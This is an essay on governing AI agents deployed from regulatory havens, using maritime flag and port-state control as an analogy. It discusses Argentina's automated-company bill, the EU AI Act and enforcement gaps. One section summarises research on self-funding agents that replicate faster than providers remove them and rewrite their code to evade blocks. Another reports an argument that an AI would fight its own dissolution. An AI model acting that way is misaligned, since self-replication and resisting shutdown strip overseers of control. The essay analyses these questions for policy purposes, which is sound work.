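# Port-state controls as a model for governing AI agents deployed from lax jurisdictions

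## Why ships can choose their regulator, and why AI agents might

Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they enter. The country where a merchant ship is registered is primarily responsible for supervising it, but owners may register almost anywhere, including in small states that earn fees from ships that may never visit them. Since 1982 European maritime authorities have checked visiting ships under a common agreement, and they can detain a dangerous ship or ban it from the region's ports.

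AI agents may pose a similar difficulty. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as changing files, publishing content or making purchases, without a person approving each step. Its deployer, the person or organisation that starts it and gives it its task and permissions, can work from a regulatory haven, a jurisdiction whose weak rules or enforcement attract activity aimed at people elsewhere. Whether anything like port inspection would help depends on what ports do for shipping, which in turn depends on what a flag does.

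### What registration does

A merchant ship takes its nationality from the country that registers it, its flag state. Tomas Heidar (2026), president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, explains in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* that Article 92 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a ship to sail under only one flag. On the high seas, its flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over it, apart from exceptions such as every state's power to seize pirates. Nobody owns the high seas, so a ship there comes under a country's law through its flag.

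Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. Some states require owners or crews to be nationals. Others run open registers, which accept foreign owners and whose flags critics call flags of convenience. SafeSeas' *Flags of convenience* repeats six features of these flags from a 1970 British report, including little or no local tax on the ship's income, freedom to hire foreign crew, and a government with neither the power nor the wish to control the ships.

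That last mark does not fit every open register today. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest (Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one poor rating on 19 criteria. The table comes from the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' body. Its criteria include results from port inspections, so it cannot show how these registers would perform without them.

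The flag state takes on duties in return for its authority. Article 94 requires it to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control in administrative, technical and social matters" over its ships, and to follow generally accepted international regulations in doing so. It must also hold an inquiry when one of its ships has an accident on the high seas that kills or seriously injures another country's nationals or badly damages the marine environment. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, sets out this duty in its *Selected Bibliography Of UNCLOS Requirements And Recommendations Related To Marine Safety Investigation*.

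In 2015 the Tribunal clarified how much these duties demand, in an advisory opinion on illegal fishing. As Heidar summarises it, the flag state must do its utmost, which means prohibiting such fishing, monitoring its ships and investigating complaints from other states. It is responsible only for its own lack of diligence, not for each offence a private ship commits, and another state can sue it over that failure. Nobody supervises the flag state between lawsuits because the convention, as SafeSeas points out, has no system for overseeing whether flag states comply.

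Article 91 also says that "there must exist a genuine link between the State and the ship", a requirement lawyers have argued over for decades. The convention does not define the link. In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission proposed it as a test that other states could apply before recognising a ship's nationality, but the treaty that governments adopted in 1958 left that consequence out. In the 1999 *Saiga* case, Guinea still argued that it did not have to recognise a ship's registration in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, because no genuine link existed. Guinea-Bissau made much the same argument about a Panamanian ship in the 2014 *Virginia G* case. The Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and is not a precondition for granting a flag.

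Critics think these judgments protect flags of convenience. Heidar answers that the Tribunal decided only that one state may not decide on its own to disregard another's flag. It has never had to rule on a flag state that registers a ship and then cannot or will not control it. That reading of the cases seems right, but a country with a badly run ship off its coast still has to accept the flag.

In 1986, a UN conference tried to specify what the link between a ship and its flag state requires. The resulting convention calls on flag states to make sure that the people who manage and operate a ship are "readily identifiable and accountable". Too few states ratified the convention for it to enter into force.

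### From Danzig to Liberia

Owners began to use foreign registers this way just after the First World War. In *Danzig*, the historian Rodney Carlisle describes the ships under Panama's flag between the wars as a mix of rum-runners, gun-runners, banana carriers and a few American liners whose owners wanted to serve alcohol during Prohibition.

The oil company Esso first registered tankers in Danzig, then a self-governing city under League of Nations protection, where they escaped seizure as German war reparations. Esso kept them there after the danger had passed, and Carlisle infers that it was avoiding German social legislation, labour conditions and economic chaos. In 1935, with the Nazi party in power in the city, Esso moved its remaining 25 tankers to Panama's register for a fee of about $151,000, or less than 60 cents a ton.

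Esso's law firm, Sullivan and Cromwell, was already known for finding the most convenient American state in which to incorporate a company. Carlisle thinks this was the model for choosing a ship's flag.

American owners mainly wanted cheaper labour. A 1954 article from the U.S. Naval Institute lists wages, repair costs, inspection and taxes as the usual explanations for the move to Panama. It reports that even the labour side, which preferred to stress the other three, conceded to a Senate committee that wages accounted for perhaps 90 per cent of the disadvantage of flying the American flag. If so, escaping safety inspection was a minor attraction, though owners who changed flags escaped it whether or not that was their aim.

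According to Carlisle (1980), in *The “American Century” Implemented*, Panama's officials were demanding so much in private payments by the end of the Second World War that shipowners wanted an alternative to the Panamanian registry. Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, had formed a development company for Liberia, and the company provided one. According to the Liberian Registry's *Sharing Our Milestones*, he helped draft the country's corporate and maritime code in 1948.

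In 1948, Roger Foster, general counsel of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, commented on a draft of Liberia's company law in a letter now in the collection of the SEC Historical Society (1948). Foster understood that an American-controlled firm, the Liberia Company, had written the draft. Foreign business interests therefore had a hand in writing the haven's rules from the start. The drafters seemed to have started from Delaware's statute, which already gave managers wide freedom, and loosened it further. For instance, the draft let a bare majority of votes approve a merger, while Delaware required two-thirds.

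The tanker *World Peace* became the first ship under the Liberian flag in March 1949. According to the Liberian Registry, Liberia's fleet overtook Panama's in gross tonnage in 1955.

The practice then spread to most of world shipping. People often confuse two measures of its extent. The share of tonnage under any foreign flag is more than 70 per cent, up from about 21.6 per cent in 1970, according to SafeSeas. For cargo ships above 1,000 gross tons, *Open Registers* (2010) reports a rise from 41.5 per cent in 1989 to 66.35 per cent in 2007. The share in open registers is smaller, with the ten largest holding 55 per cent of world tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025).

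Where a ship is registered now has little to do with where its owner is based. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) lists Greece as the largest shipowning country and Liberia as the largest register, with 447 million of the world's 2.5 billion deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity). Only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to ISL.

### The Amoco Cadiz and the Paris memorandum

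In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and broke into three parts, spilling more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission* attributes the accident to a steering gear failure, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and weak safety management on board. Liberia, as the flag state, was responsible for supervising these matters, but the oil came ashore in France.

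Several western European maritime authorities had by then agreed to inspect foreign ships. Their Hague memorandum of 1978 dealt mainly with seafarers' living and working conditions. According to the official history of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), the Hague agreement was about to take effect when the tanker ran aground. The public outcry led governments to widen the agreement's scope. Fourteen countries signed the Paris MoU, which also covered safety at sea and pollution, in January 1982, and it came into operation on 1 July.

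The Paris MoU is an administrative agreement between maritime authorities that at first covered compliance with seven existing international conventions (Paris MoU, 2022). It now has 27 member authorities, covering most of coastal Europe plus Canada, with Russia suspended (Paris MoU, *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*).

The agreement did not change the law of flags. An owner could still register a ship in Monrovia, and France still had to recognise the flag. But the port state could now also inspect the ship against standards that most states had accepted on paper, and the owner could avoid that inspection only by staying away from the port.

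### The four locations of an AI agent

A ship's registration, ownership and charter can be spread over several countries. ISL's *The world merchant fleet sails under a foreign flag* gives the example of the *Galaxy Leader*, a hijacked car carrier with a Bahamian flag, a Japanese charterer, an owning company on the Isle of Man, and Israel recorded as its country of ownership.

With an AI agent, four places matter, and all four can differ:

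- where the deployer lives;
- where the deployer's company has its registration;
- where the model runs, meaning the data centre whose machines do the computing;
- where the effects fall, on the people and systems that the agent deals with.

Brian Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, gives an example in which the deployer, the company running the AI, the computing and the harm are all in different countries, though it concerns a text-generating model and not an agent. A firm wants to influence an election in a neighbouring country with AI-written misinformation, which its home country forbids. It sets up a holding company in Bermuda, which runs the model in a data centre it leases in Brazil. The algorithm is licensed from Ireland, the training data comes from somewhere with little online privacy protection, and the profits go to Guernsey.

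The company's place of registration most resembles a flag, because the deployer can choose it by filing papers. The resemblance is loose because no treaty gives an AI agent a nationality, whereas a ship must have one flag, which determines whose law governs it on the high seas. A deployer who dislikes the rules where the model runs can often rent machines somewhere else. The place where the effects fall is the hardest to change, because someone who wants to sway voters or sell to customers in a country has to reach people there.

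### Nussbaum's argument and its missing premise

Nussbaum, who teaches cybersecurity and homeland security at the University at Albany, draws mainly on money laundering but also uses ships, the comparison relevant here.

1. Governments will regulate AI unevenly, and some places will gain by being lenient, as Panama and Liberia do with ships and Delaware does with companies.
2. Enough owners will exploit those differences to undermine the stricter rules seriously.
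3. Owners of large ships have already built such a system, although ships are "massive and easily trackable physical assets".
4. AI systems are harder to find or seize than ships, and data crosses borders almost instantly.
5. Constraining AI systems will therefore be even harder than constraining ships.

The first two premises fit the history of ship registers well, and Nussbaum does not overstate them, since he expects only some owners to go offshore. He also grants that in 2023 the most effective systems belonged mostly to large firms with much to lose. His worry depends on models becoming smaller and cheaper to run.

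The problem is the third premise. Shipowners chose who registered them, who taxed them and whose labour law they worked under, but in European ports after 1982 they largely did not choose who inspected them. Nussbaum's essay covers flag states but leaves out port-state control.

Once port control is taken into account, Nussbaum's argument needs another premise, because a ship still has to come into port. Its owner earns money by carrying goods to particular places, where officials the owner did not choose can inspect the hull, crew and papers. This dependence on ports helps the authorities more than a ship's size and ease of tracking do, since an inspector can find a docked ship without tracking it. Nussbaum's conclusion would follow much more securely if AI systems depended on nothing comparable, but the essay does not show that.

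An AI agent needs machines to run on and a model to run, and for many tasks it also needs a way to pay, an account in somebody's name or a website that will accept its requests. Each of these is an access point, a service whose provider can refuse the agent. Nussbaum comes close to this idea when he predicts that governments will deputise large technology companies to improve compliance, as they have deputised banks to fight money laundering. He also warns that this may not work very well, because so much dirty money still gets through the banks.

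The parallel between ships and AI agents may not hold. A ship is physically present in port, while an agent can use a website in one country by sending requests from another. Ports belong to states or answer to them, but most of the access points for agents belong to private companies that want to keep their customers. Even in shipping, some vessels evade controls, for example by sailing under false flags. Applying port-state control to AI depends on whether agents from lenient jurisdictions have to pass through some equivalent of a port, and whether the providers of computing power, payments, accounts and websites could inspect them there and refuse the bad ones.

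## Which havens for AI agents exist or are being built

A deployer could try to avoid strict rules in three ways. It could use a state that offers a convenient legal form, such as a company that needs no human staff. It could use a state that refuses to help foreign courts and police, whatever that state's own laws require. Or it could operate outside any state's company law by running an untethered agent, perhaps on private hardware. An agent is untethered if nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution.

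A company formed under a lax law still has a name, an address and possibly some assets. Where a state refuses to cooperate, investigators may know who the deployer is and still be unable to act. When the US Justice Department charged Maksim Yakubets over banking malware in 2019, he was in Russia, whose constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens. Such a refusal already protects people who run harmful software and would presumably protect someone running a harmful agent, whereas with an untethered agent prosecutors have nobody to charge.

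The clearest attempt to build a convenient legal form for AI agents is in Argentina.

### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's companies law, in force since 1972. Much of the bill loosens ordinary company law, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. For example, founders could leave a company's purpose open, and owners could send their disputes to arbitration under foreign law. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), officials promote the reform as having three main parts: no regulation of AI itself, a new category of non-human corporation, and a low corporate tax rate to attract technology investment.

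The government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) deals with automated companies in one short article, Article 14. It covers a company of any type that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. The founders must declare this in the statutes and put "Automatizada" in the company's name. The company is liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause to third parties, but Article 14 sets no minimum for those assets and does not require insurance.

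Article 1 of the draft requires an ordinary company to have at least one member (shareholder), although The Next Web reports that AI agents could own and operate a company with none. The member can be another company, and Article 24 lets one single-member company belong to another, so no shareholder has to be human. Articles 20 and 21 forbid hidden partners and front men and make them liable without limit, but this helps victims only if they can find them.

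A separate part of the bill creates a company type for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). In a DAO, members usually hold digital tokens, and software on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, carries out some or all of the group's rules for voting and paying out money. Although this is the bill's most autonomous format, it gives people three roles:

- **Legal representative.** One or more human beings must represent the DAO in every act that needs human intervention, and the public register must record their appointment.
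- **Promoter.** The person who signs the founding document must give a name, address and tax number, and answers without limit for the company's obligations at formation.
- **Compliance officer.** A human must take this post wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply.

The promoter's duty ends once the DAO is properly registered, so it would do little for most victims, even though it sounds the heaviest. Someone harmed by an agent a year later could claim against the company's own assets or sue the representative. But under Article 257, which applies to DAOs by default, representatives are liable only for fraud, abuse of their powers, or breaches of the law, the statutes or their instructions.

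Article 3 offers a better way to hold the people behind either kind of company liable. A court or arbitrator may disregard a company's separate legal personality when someone uses it to break the law or frustrate the rights of third parties, and the victim need not prove an intention to defraud. Liability then passes to the members or controllers. But courts must use this power narrowly, and a victim abroad would probably have to pursue the case in Argentina.

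The registrars would learn little about the agents themselves. Each company's file would be public and free to consult, but would contain no accounting or business information. Registrars could demand financial statements only where the law provides for it, and could not add conditions of their own. A foreign bank or website could tell from the word "Automatizada" that software runs the company, but not what the software does or who configured it.

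### The bill in the Senate

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He told senators there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The doubts at that stage concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

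The bill then stalled until the committee took it up again on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Within days, the government compromised on the bill's most distinctive feature when Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party's senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concludes that this rules out a company with no human participation.

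That conclusion may be premature because, according to the same newspaper, the responsible person could be a human being or a legal person, and Bullrich wanted the company's management to include at least one legal person fit to control the automated systems. If a legal person is enough, one company could vouch for another without making any human responsible. But Bullrich also spoke of "responsables físicos", meaning human beings, so whether a human must be responsible depends largely on the final wording.

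*El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (Beraza, 2026) reports that on 29 August the ruling party was still negotiating changes to win votes. Some of the resistance was unrelated to AI. *Resolución Nº 14*, from the provincial Senado de Corrientes, objects that several articles, including those on registration, may intrude on the powers of the provinces. A competing bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, but its title refers to "human responsibility".

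### Harari's objection and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that a company without a clearly accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that corporate law exists to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari noted that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and later ruled the region as a private empire, and he warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia".

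Milei published his answer, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026), on 18 June. In it he discusses several more of Harari's points: that AI is good at finding loopholes, that nobody can send it to prison, and that it would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would be like death.

Milei's main reply is that legal personality lets an organisation own assets and gathers the claims against it in one place. If AI-run firms are riskier than human-run ones, he argues, victims have even more need of identifiable assets. If an AI cheated him, he would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection at all. A court could seize the company's property or dissolve the company. As for the Dutch East India Company, its abuses came from powers the state had delegated to it, including military force and the right to conclude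 treaties.

Milei is right about the Dutch company, and an automated company would have no army. His argument about assets also works well if nobody would otherwise answer for the agent. More often, though, the deployer would be personally liable, and registration can then leave victims worse off. Article 18 limits members' liability to what they agreed to contribute. If a deployer puts $10,000 into an automated company and its agent causes $1 million in losses, the victims share the $10,000 and any profits still in the company, unless a court makes the members liable under Article 3. Shipowners have long put each ship in its own company to limit their liability in much the same way. Compulsory capital or insurance would reduce the shortfall, but Milei mentions neither in his reply.

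Milei also thinks Harari contradicts himself, because if bankruptcy is death to an AI, an AI should be more careful than a human executive, who risks only prison. This assumes the agent cares about the company's survival. Whether it does depends on how its developer trained it and what task its deployer set. Even an agent that does care has little reason for caution once the company is close to failing anyway.

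Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. This objection only partly applies to the draft, which gives legal personality to the company and treats the software as something the company uses. Harari's question about who is responsible for the result applies whether or not an agent has rights.

### Company forms that already exist

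Several US states wrote company law for software before Argentina. Vermont created a blockchain-based limited liability company in 2018. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law that lets a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) register as a limited liability company and declare itself "algorithmically managed". Tennessee and Utah later passed DAO laws, and in 2024 Wyoming added a nonprofit form for groups of at least 100 members.

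The Marshall Islands, which already had one of the largest ship registers, passed a DAO law in 2022. Like Wyoming, it offers foreigners a local legal form without requiring them to live there. Both require a registered agent (a local representative who receives legal papers), a service that commercial firms sell. The named human representative in Argentina's draft would be a stricter condition. However, legislators wrote the Marshall Islands and Wyoming laws mainly for groups of cryptocurrency users, and a form designed for hundreds of voting members is an odd fit for one deployer with one AI agent.

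A deployer may not need a special law at all. The American law professor Shawn Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that existing company law already lets software control a company. In outline, the argument runs:

1. A person forms a limited liability company and is its only member.
2. The company's operating agreement commits it to act on the decisions of a piece of software.
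3. The person withdraws, and the company carries on under the agreement with no members.

Step 3 is the weak point because American statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for some months, and Bayern's argument works only if the operating agreement can override that rule. A court might well reject that reading. A deployer can avoid this legal risk and get nearly the same practical result by staying on as a member and doing whatever the software recommends, though victims would then have a person to find.

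In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's argument but was much more pessimistic about its consequences. He argued that algorithms could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that they would succeed first in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. Governments, particularly in the United States, often do not know who controls the companies they charter. Companies can also move their registration easily, and states compete for the fees, so he thought it virtually impossible for any one government to enforce a ban on algorithmic control.

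LoPucki's argument about company charters parallels the history of ship registers, and its account of competition between states is persuasive. But its conclusion is about controlling companies where they are registered. A charter lets an agent sign contracts and own property, but it does not oblige a bank or cloud provider in another country to accept the company as a customer.

### Agents with no accountable deployer

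An untethered agent could operate without a company. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) examines an extreme version, a persistent AI system that pays for its own operation and acts online without continuing human involvement. The paper sets out four levels.

At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the agent's money, accounts and computing power, and can stop it by withdrawing them. A level 2 agent controls its own funds, and its expected revenue over a given period at least equals what it spends on running the model, tools, rented machines, transaction fees and failed attempts. It still depends on a particular host or account, so shutting that down can disable the agent however much money it has.

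A level 3 agent can start new copies of itself elsewhere. It survives as long as copies appear faster than providers remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown in the paper's notation). A level 4 agent also changes its methods and code when platforms block its activity.

Parts of a haven for AI agents already exist. Software can hold a cryptocurrency wallet, and some suppliers of models and computing accept cryptocurrency. One developer reported that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A chatbot called Truth Terminal manages a social media account and a wallet, and a project called Spore.fun lets agents reproduce and compete with one another. Most such systems depend on a single source of income, typically the sale of joke cryptocurrencies, and a change in one platform's policy could end it.

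Nobody has yet shown all the parts working together. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that fully self-sovereign agents do not exist, and that there is limited evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. Some of their evidence for doubt is out of date, because agents have improved a great deal since the 2025 test they cite, in which leading agents completed about 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. Their point about profit is stronger, because the usual tests do not measure income and running costs together. The $200 from the blog posts, for example, is revenue, and the developer's computing costs could have exceeded it.

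They also argue that control by cloud companies, platforms and governments "affects prevalence, not existence". That is probably true, but a regulator would still gain a lot from making such agents rare. They respond that a few systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown could do damage out of proportion to their number, as early malware did. How much rarity would reduce the danger therefore depends on whether level 3 copying works against providers who are trying to stop it, which remains hypothetical.

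An agent that runs a downloaded model on its deployer's own machines does not need a cloud company or a model supplier, so neither can cut it off. It still needs a building, electricity and somebody to replace broken parts, so there is a person behind it, but that person is hard to find.

Qu and colleagues expect the first self-funding agents to share their earnings with their developers, because developers have little reason to build something that pays them nothing. Investigators could try to follow those payments, which may help with the search. Agents that someone releases as an experiment or out of malice, and never profits from, would be harder to find.

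The paper's position on legal identity falls between Milei's and Harari's. It suggests giving agents limited legal personality, so that courts could fine an agent, freeze its funds or require it to post a bond. It warns that full personhood could become a liability shield, and it would keep some liability on anyone who materially enables the agent or benefits from it. Argentina's Article 14 provides assets for a victim to claim against, but leaves the liability of those who enable or benefit from the agent to the general rules on disregarding a company's separate legal personality.

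### Whether deployers have moved

Ship registers grew because owners such as Esso moved their ships. Argentina's bill cannot have had a similar effect by the end of August 2026, because nobody could yet register an automated company. Nussbaum predicts in an essay that AI deployers will relocate, and the Argentine government wants to attract AI ventures that, in The Next Web's description, would rather not answer to a regulator or keep a human board.

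Counting relocations could also mislead in both directions. A deployer in Paris can form a company in Wyoming or the Marshall Islands without leaving home, so an offshore company doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has moved. The deployer also remains within reach of French law unless they leave, hide, or keep their connection to the agent secret.

Firms that do move may have reasons other than escaping oversight, as the American shipowners who went to Panama for cheaper labour did. If Argentina passes its bill and AI companies move there, the low tax rate could explain many of the moves, but the companies' former regulators would still lose oversight of them.

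## What legal power a state has over a foreign ship or a foreign agent

When a deployer moves its company to a haven, the countries where its agent acts still have some legal power over it. Lawyers distinguish the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. A state can often make rules that cover conduct abroad, but it can normally enforce them only at home, where it controls people or property.

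The classic case on this distinction is that of the French steamer *Lotus*, which struck a Turkish ship on the high seas in August 1926, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the authorities arrested its officer of the watch. France objected that only the flag state could try him. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey, but it also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could therefore apply its law to the collision, but it could arrest the officer only because the ship had come into port. Governments later agreed that only the flag state or the accused's own country may prosecute after such a collision, but the broader distinction between applying a law and enforcing it still stands.

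### Why a port state may act

A port lies in a state's internal waters, where the state has the same sovereignty as on land. Foreign ships may pass peacefully through the territorial sea outside, but they have no general right to enter a port. The main exceptions are a customary right to shelter when lives are in danger and trade treaties that promise access.

Because a state can refuse a foreign ship entry to its ports, it can also set conditions for entry. Article 25 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets the state take the steps needed to prevent ships from breaching those conditions. Article 219 also requires the state, as far as practicable, to stop a ship in port from sailing if officials find that it violates international seaworthiness rules and threatens to pollute the sea.

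A port state can set its own conditions for ships that enter its ports. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the United States passed a law in 1990 that phased in double hulls for tankers calling at its ports, two years before the IMO adopted a similar rule. European inspectors mostly enforce international conventions instead, chiefly SOLAS on safety, MARPOL on pollution, STCW on crew training and the Maritime Labour Convention on working conditions. The parties to SOLAS and MARPOL register about 99 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage.

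If Dutch inspectors detain a Panamanian ship in Rotterdam for a defective lifeboat, they are applying a standard that Panama has accepted and should already have enforced. Panama, as the flag state, can dispute the inspectors' findings, but it can hardly complain that the Netherlands invented the rule.

### Ships from outside the conventions

If the conventions applied only to ships from member states, owners could escape them by registering elsewhere. The "no more favourable treatment" rule prevents this. Under Article 5 of MARPOL, parties must apply the convention's requirements to the ships of non-parties as far as necessary to ensure that those ships are treated no better. The other three conventions contain similar rules, and the Paris MoU follows them.

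A treaty cannot bind a state that never joined it, but the rule is usually defended as a condition on the ship rather than a duty on its flag state. An owner who does not accept the condition can trade elsewhere. A ship from a non-party state may get a more thorough inspection, because it has no valid convention certificate and inspectors have to judge its equipment and crew for themselves.

Port states also accept limits on discrimination. Under a 1923 convention on maritime ports, the parties promised to treat each other's ships equally, whatever their flag. The law of the sea convention forbids a port state from discriminating against any state's ships when using its powers against pollution. Inspectors may therefore detain a ship for being unsafe, but not for its flag alone. They may still inspect a register's ships more often if those ships have frequently failed inspections, since that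 is evidence of risk. Sanctions, however, can target a flag directly. In April 2022 the European Union closed its ports to most Russian-flagged ships, whatever their condition.

### Oil dumped at sea and the false record

Detention deals with a ship's condition in port. Dumping oil is harder to police because it ends before the ship arrives and usually happens outside the port state's waters.

Article 218 of the convention gives port states an unusual power here. If a ship is voluntarily in port, the state may investigate and prosecute an illegal discharge on the high seas, even one that did the state no harm. The power has limits:

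- If the discharge took place in another country's waters, the port state generally needs a request from that country, the flag state or a country that the pollution damaged or threatened. It can act without one if the pollution reached, or was likely to reach, its own waters.
- The flag state can usually take over the case within six months, unless it has repeatedly neglected its duties or the coastal state has suffered major damage.
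- The penalty for a discharge beyond the territorial sea can only be a fine.

States have seldom used Article 218. A port state has difficulty proving what a ship pumped into the sea weeks earlier, and it probably gains little from punishing harm to another state's waters.

The United States, which never joined the convention, prosecutes the false record of the dumping instead of the dumping itself. MARPOL requires larger ships to keep an oil record book, in which the crew log what they do with oily waste. If a crew dumps waste on the high seas, leaves it out of the book and then enters an American port, US law treats the ship as presenting the book to the Coast Guard, which makes the false record an offence committed in the United States. Ian Ralby, a maritime consultant, compared this method in Diplomatic Courier in May 2026 to asking visitors on an entry form whether they are terrorists,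 because the government can prosecute a false answer even if it has no jurisdiction over what the visitor did abroad. Ralby also writes that only the flag state or the coastal state can try the dumping itself, but this overlooks Article 218.

In 2008, in the case of Kun Yun Jho, chief engineer of the tanker *Pacific Ruby*, a federal appeals court held that the duty to "maintain" an oil record book includes making sure that it is not knowingly inaccurate when the ship enters an American port. The court rejected the argument, which defendants have made, that the offence happens when the engineer writes the false entry, far from American waters.

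The fines can be large. In 2013 an engineer on the *Caribbean Princess*, a cruise ship registered in Bermuda, told British authorities that the crew had dumped oily waste off the English coast. The British passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard, which examined the ship in New York. Princess Cruise Lines later pleaded guilty to seven felonies for the pollution and its concealment, and paid $40 million. The court can award informers up to half of some of these fines, so they have a strong incentive to come forward.

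This method cannot be used against a crew that dumps oil on the high seas and records it honestly, because the crew has told no lie. American officials would normally refer the dumping to the flag state. The method also depends on a treaty that requires the ship to carry the record, and on inspectors who can compare the record with the pipes and tanks on board. No treaty requires an AI agent to keep such a log, and if a log does exist, the deployer may store it on a server abroad.

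### What the EU AI Act covers

AI agents don't enter ports, so legislators need some other link to their territory. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act uses several. The Act applies to providers, the firms that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, if they put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to deployers based in the Union, and to providers and deployers outside the Union if their system's output is used inside it.

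Lawmakers had outsourcing in mind when they wrote this last rule. If a European company hires a contractor abroad to assess job applicants with AI and send back the results, somebody in Europe plainly uses the output. The rule fits less well if an agent run from Argentina breaks into a French database, because nobody in France uses the output. A prosecutor could point out that the Act's definition of an AI system mentions outputs that influence "virtual environments", which describes commands sent to a server quite well. But the Act's preamble refers to output intended for use in the Union, which suggests a narrower reading.

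The Act also tries to give European authorities somebody to contact. Before selling a high-risk system in the Union, a foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative there, who keeps the technical documents available and cooperates with the authorities. Foreign providers of general-purpose models, which are large models that can do many kinds of task, have a similar duty, though many open-source models are exempt. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the authorities. Foreign deployers don't need a representative, and representatives don't have to hold money to pay a provider's fines.

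Most of this is not yet in force for high-risk systems. On 29 June 2026 the Council approved an amendment that postponed the high-risk duties (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as education and the administration of justice, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

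### How well the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act suits AI agents poorly. Its strictest duties depend mainly on a system's intended use, but an agent's risk depends on the tools and permissions its deployer later gives it. Most agents count as AI systems, but many may not count as high-risk. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a provider could no longer escape the high-risk category merely by adding a disclaimer to its terms of service, but classification is still difficult. In an earlier expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40 per cent did not clearly belong in any risk category.

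The rules on human oversight have a similar weakness. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that deployers, who are closest to what an agent does, have no clear duty to adopt all the recommended oversight measures. A stop button also helps little when an agent works faster than its supervisor can follow or has already done something irreversible.

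Like AI systems, ships change after certification. Their hulls rust and their crews leave, so port inspectors check them again. European authorities could recheck AI systems in a similar way, using their powers to demand documents, inspect business premises, order a system off the market and impose fines. In some circumstances, they can also ask internet companies and other third parties to restrict access to the interfaces through which people and software use a system.

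This last power most closely resembles port state control, because a European internet company can comply even if the foreign provider ignores the authorities. But it works mainly on services that Europeans visit. An agent that visits European websites from abroad does not pass through the blocked interface, so the authorities would need the website or some other access point to refuse it.

They would also need staff. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had 125 employees across six units in late 2025. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for such models wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit alone. The office pays senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year. METR, a private organisation with about 30 staff that mainly evaluates the risks of AI agents, offers research engineers $200,000 to $340,000.

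### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

European privacy law has applied to foreign companies for longer than the AI Act has, and its record shows that a legal claim may achieve little without a way to enforce it. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from public websites and built a search engine that it sells mainly to police. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, and British law has an equivalent rule. Five national authorities fined Clearview.

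| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

As far as is publicly known, Clearview has paid none of the €95.7 million in EU penalties. The company has no office in the Union and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. It has a point in practice, because American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. A British tribunal cancelled a separate fine in 2023, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the regulator did have jurisdiction, which settled much of the argument about the rule's reach but did not bring in any money.

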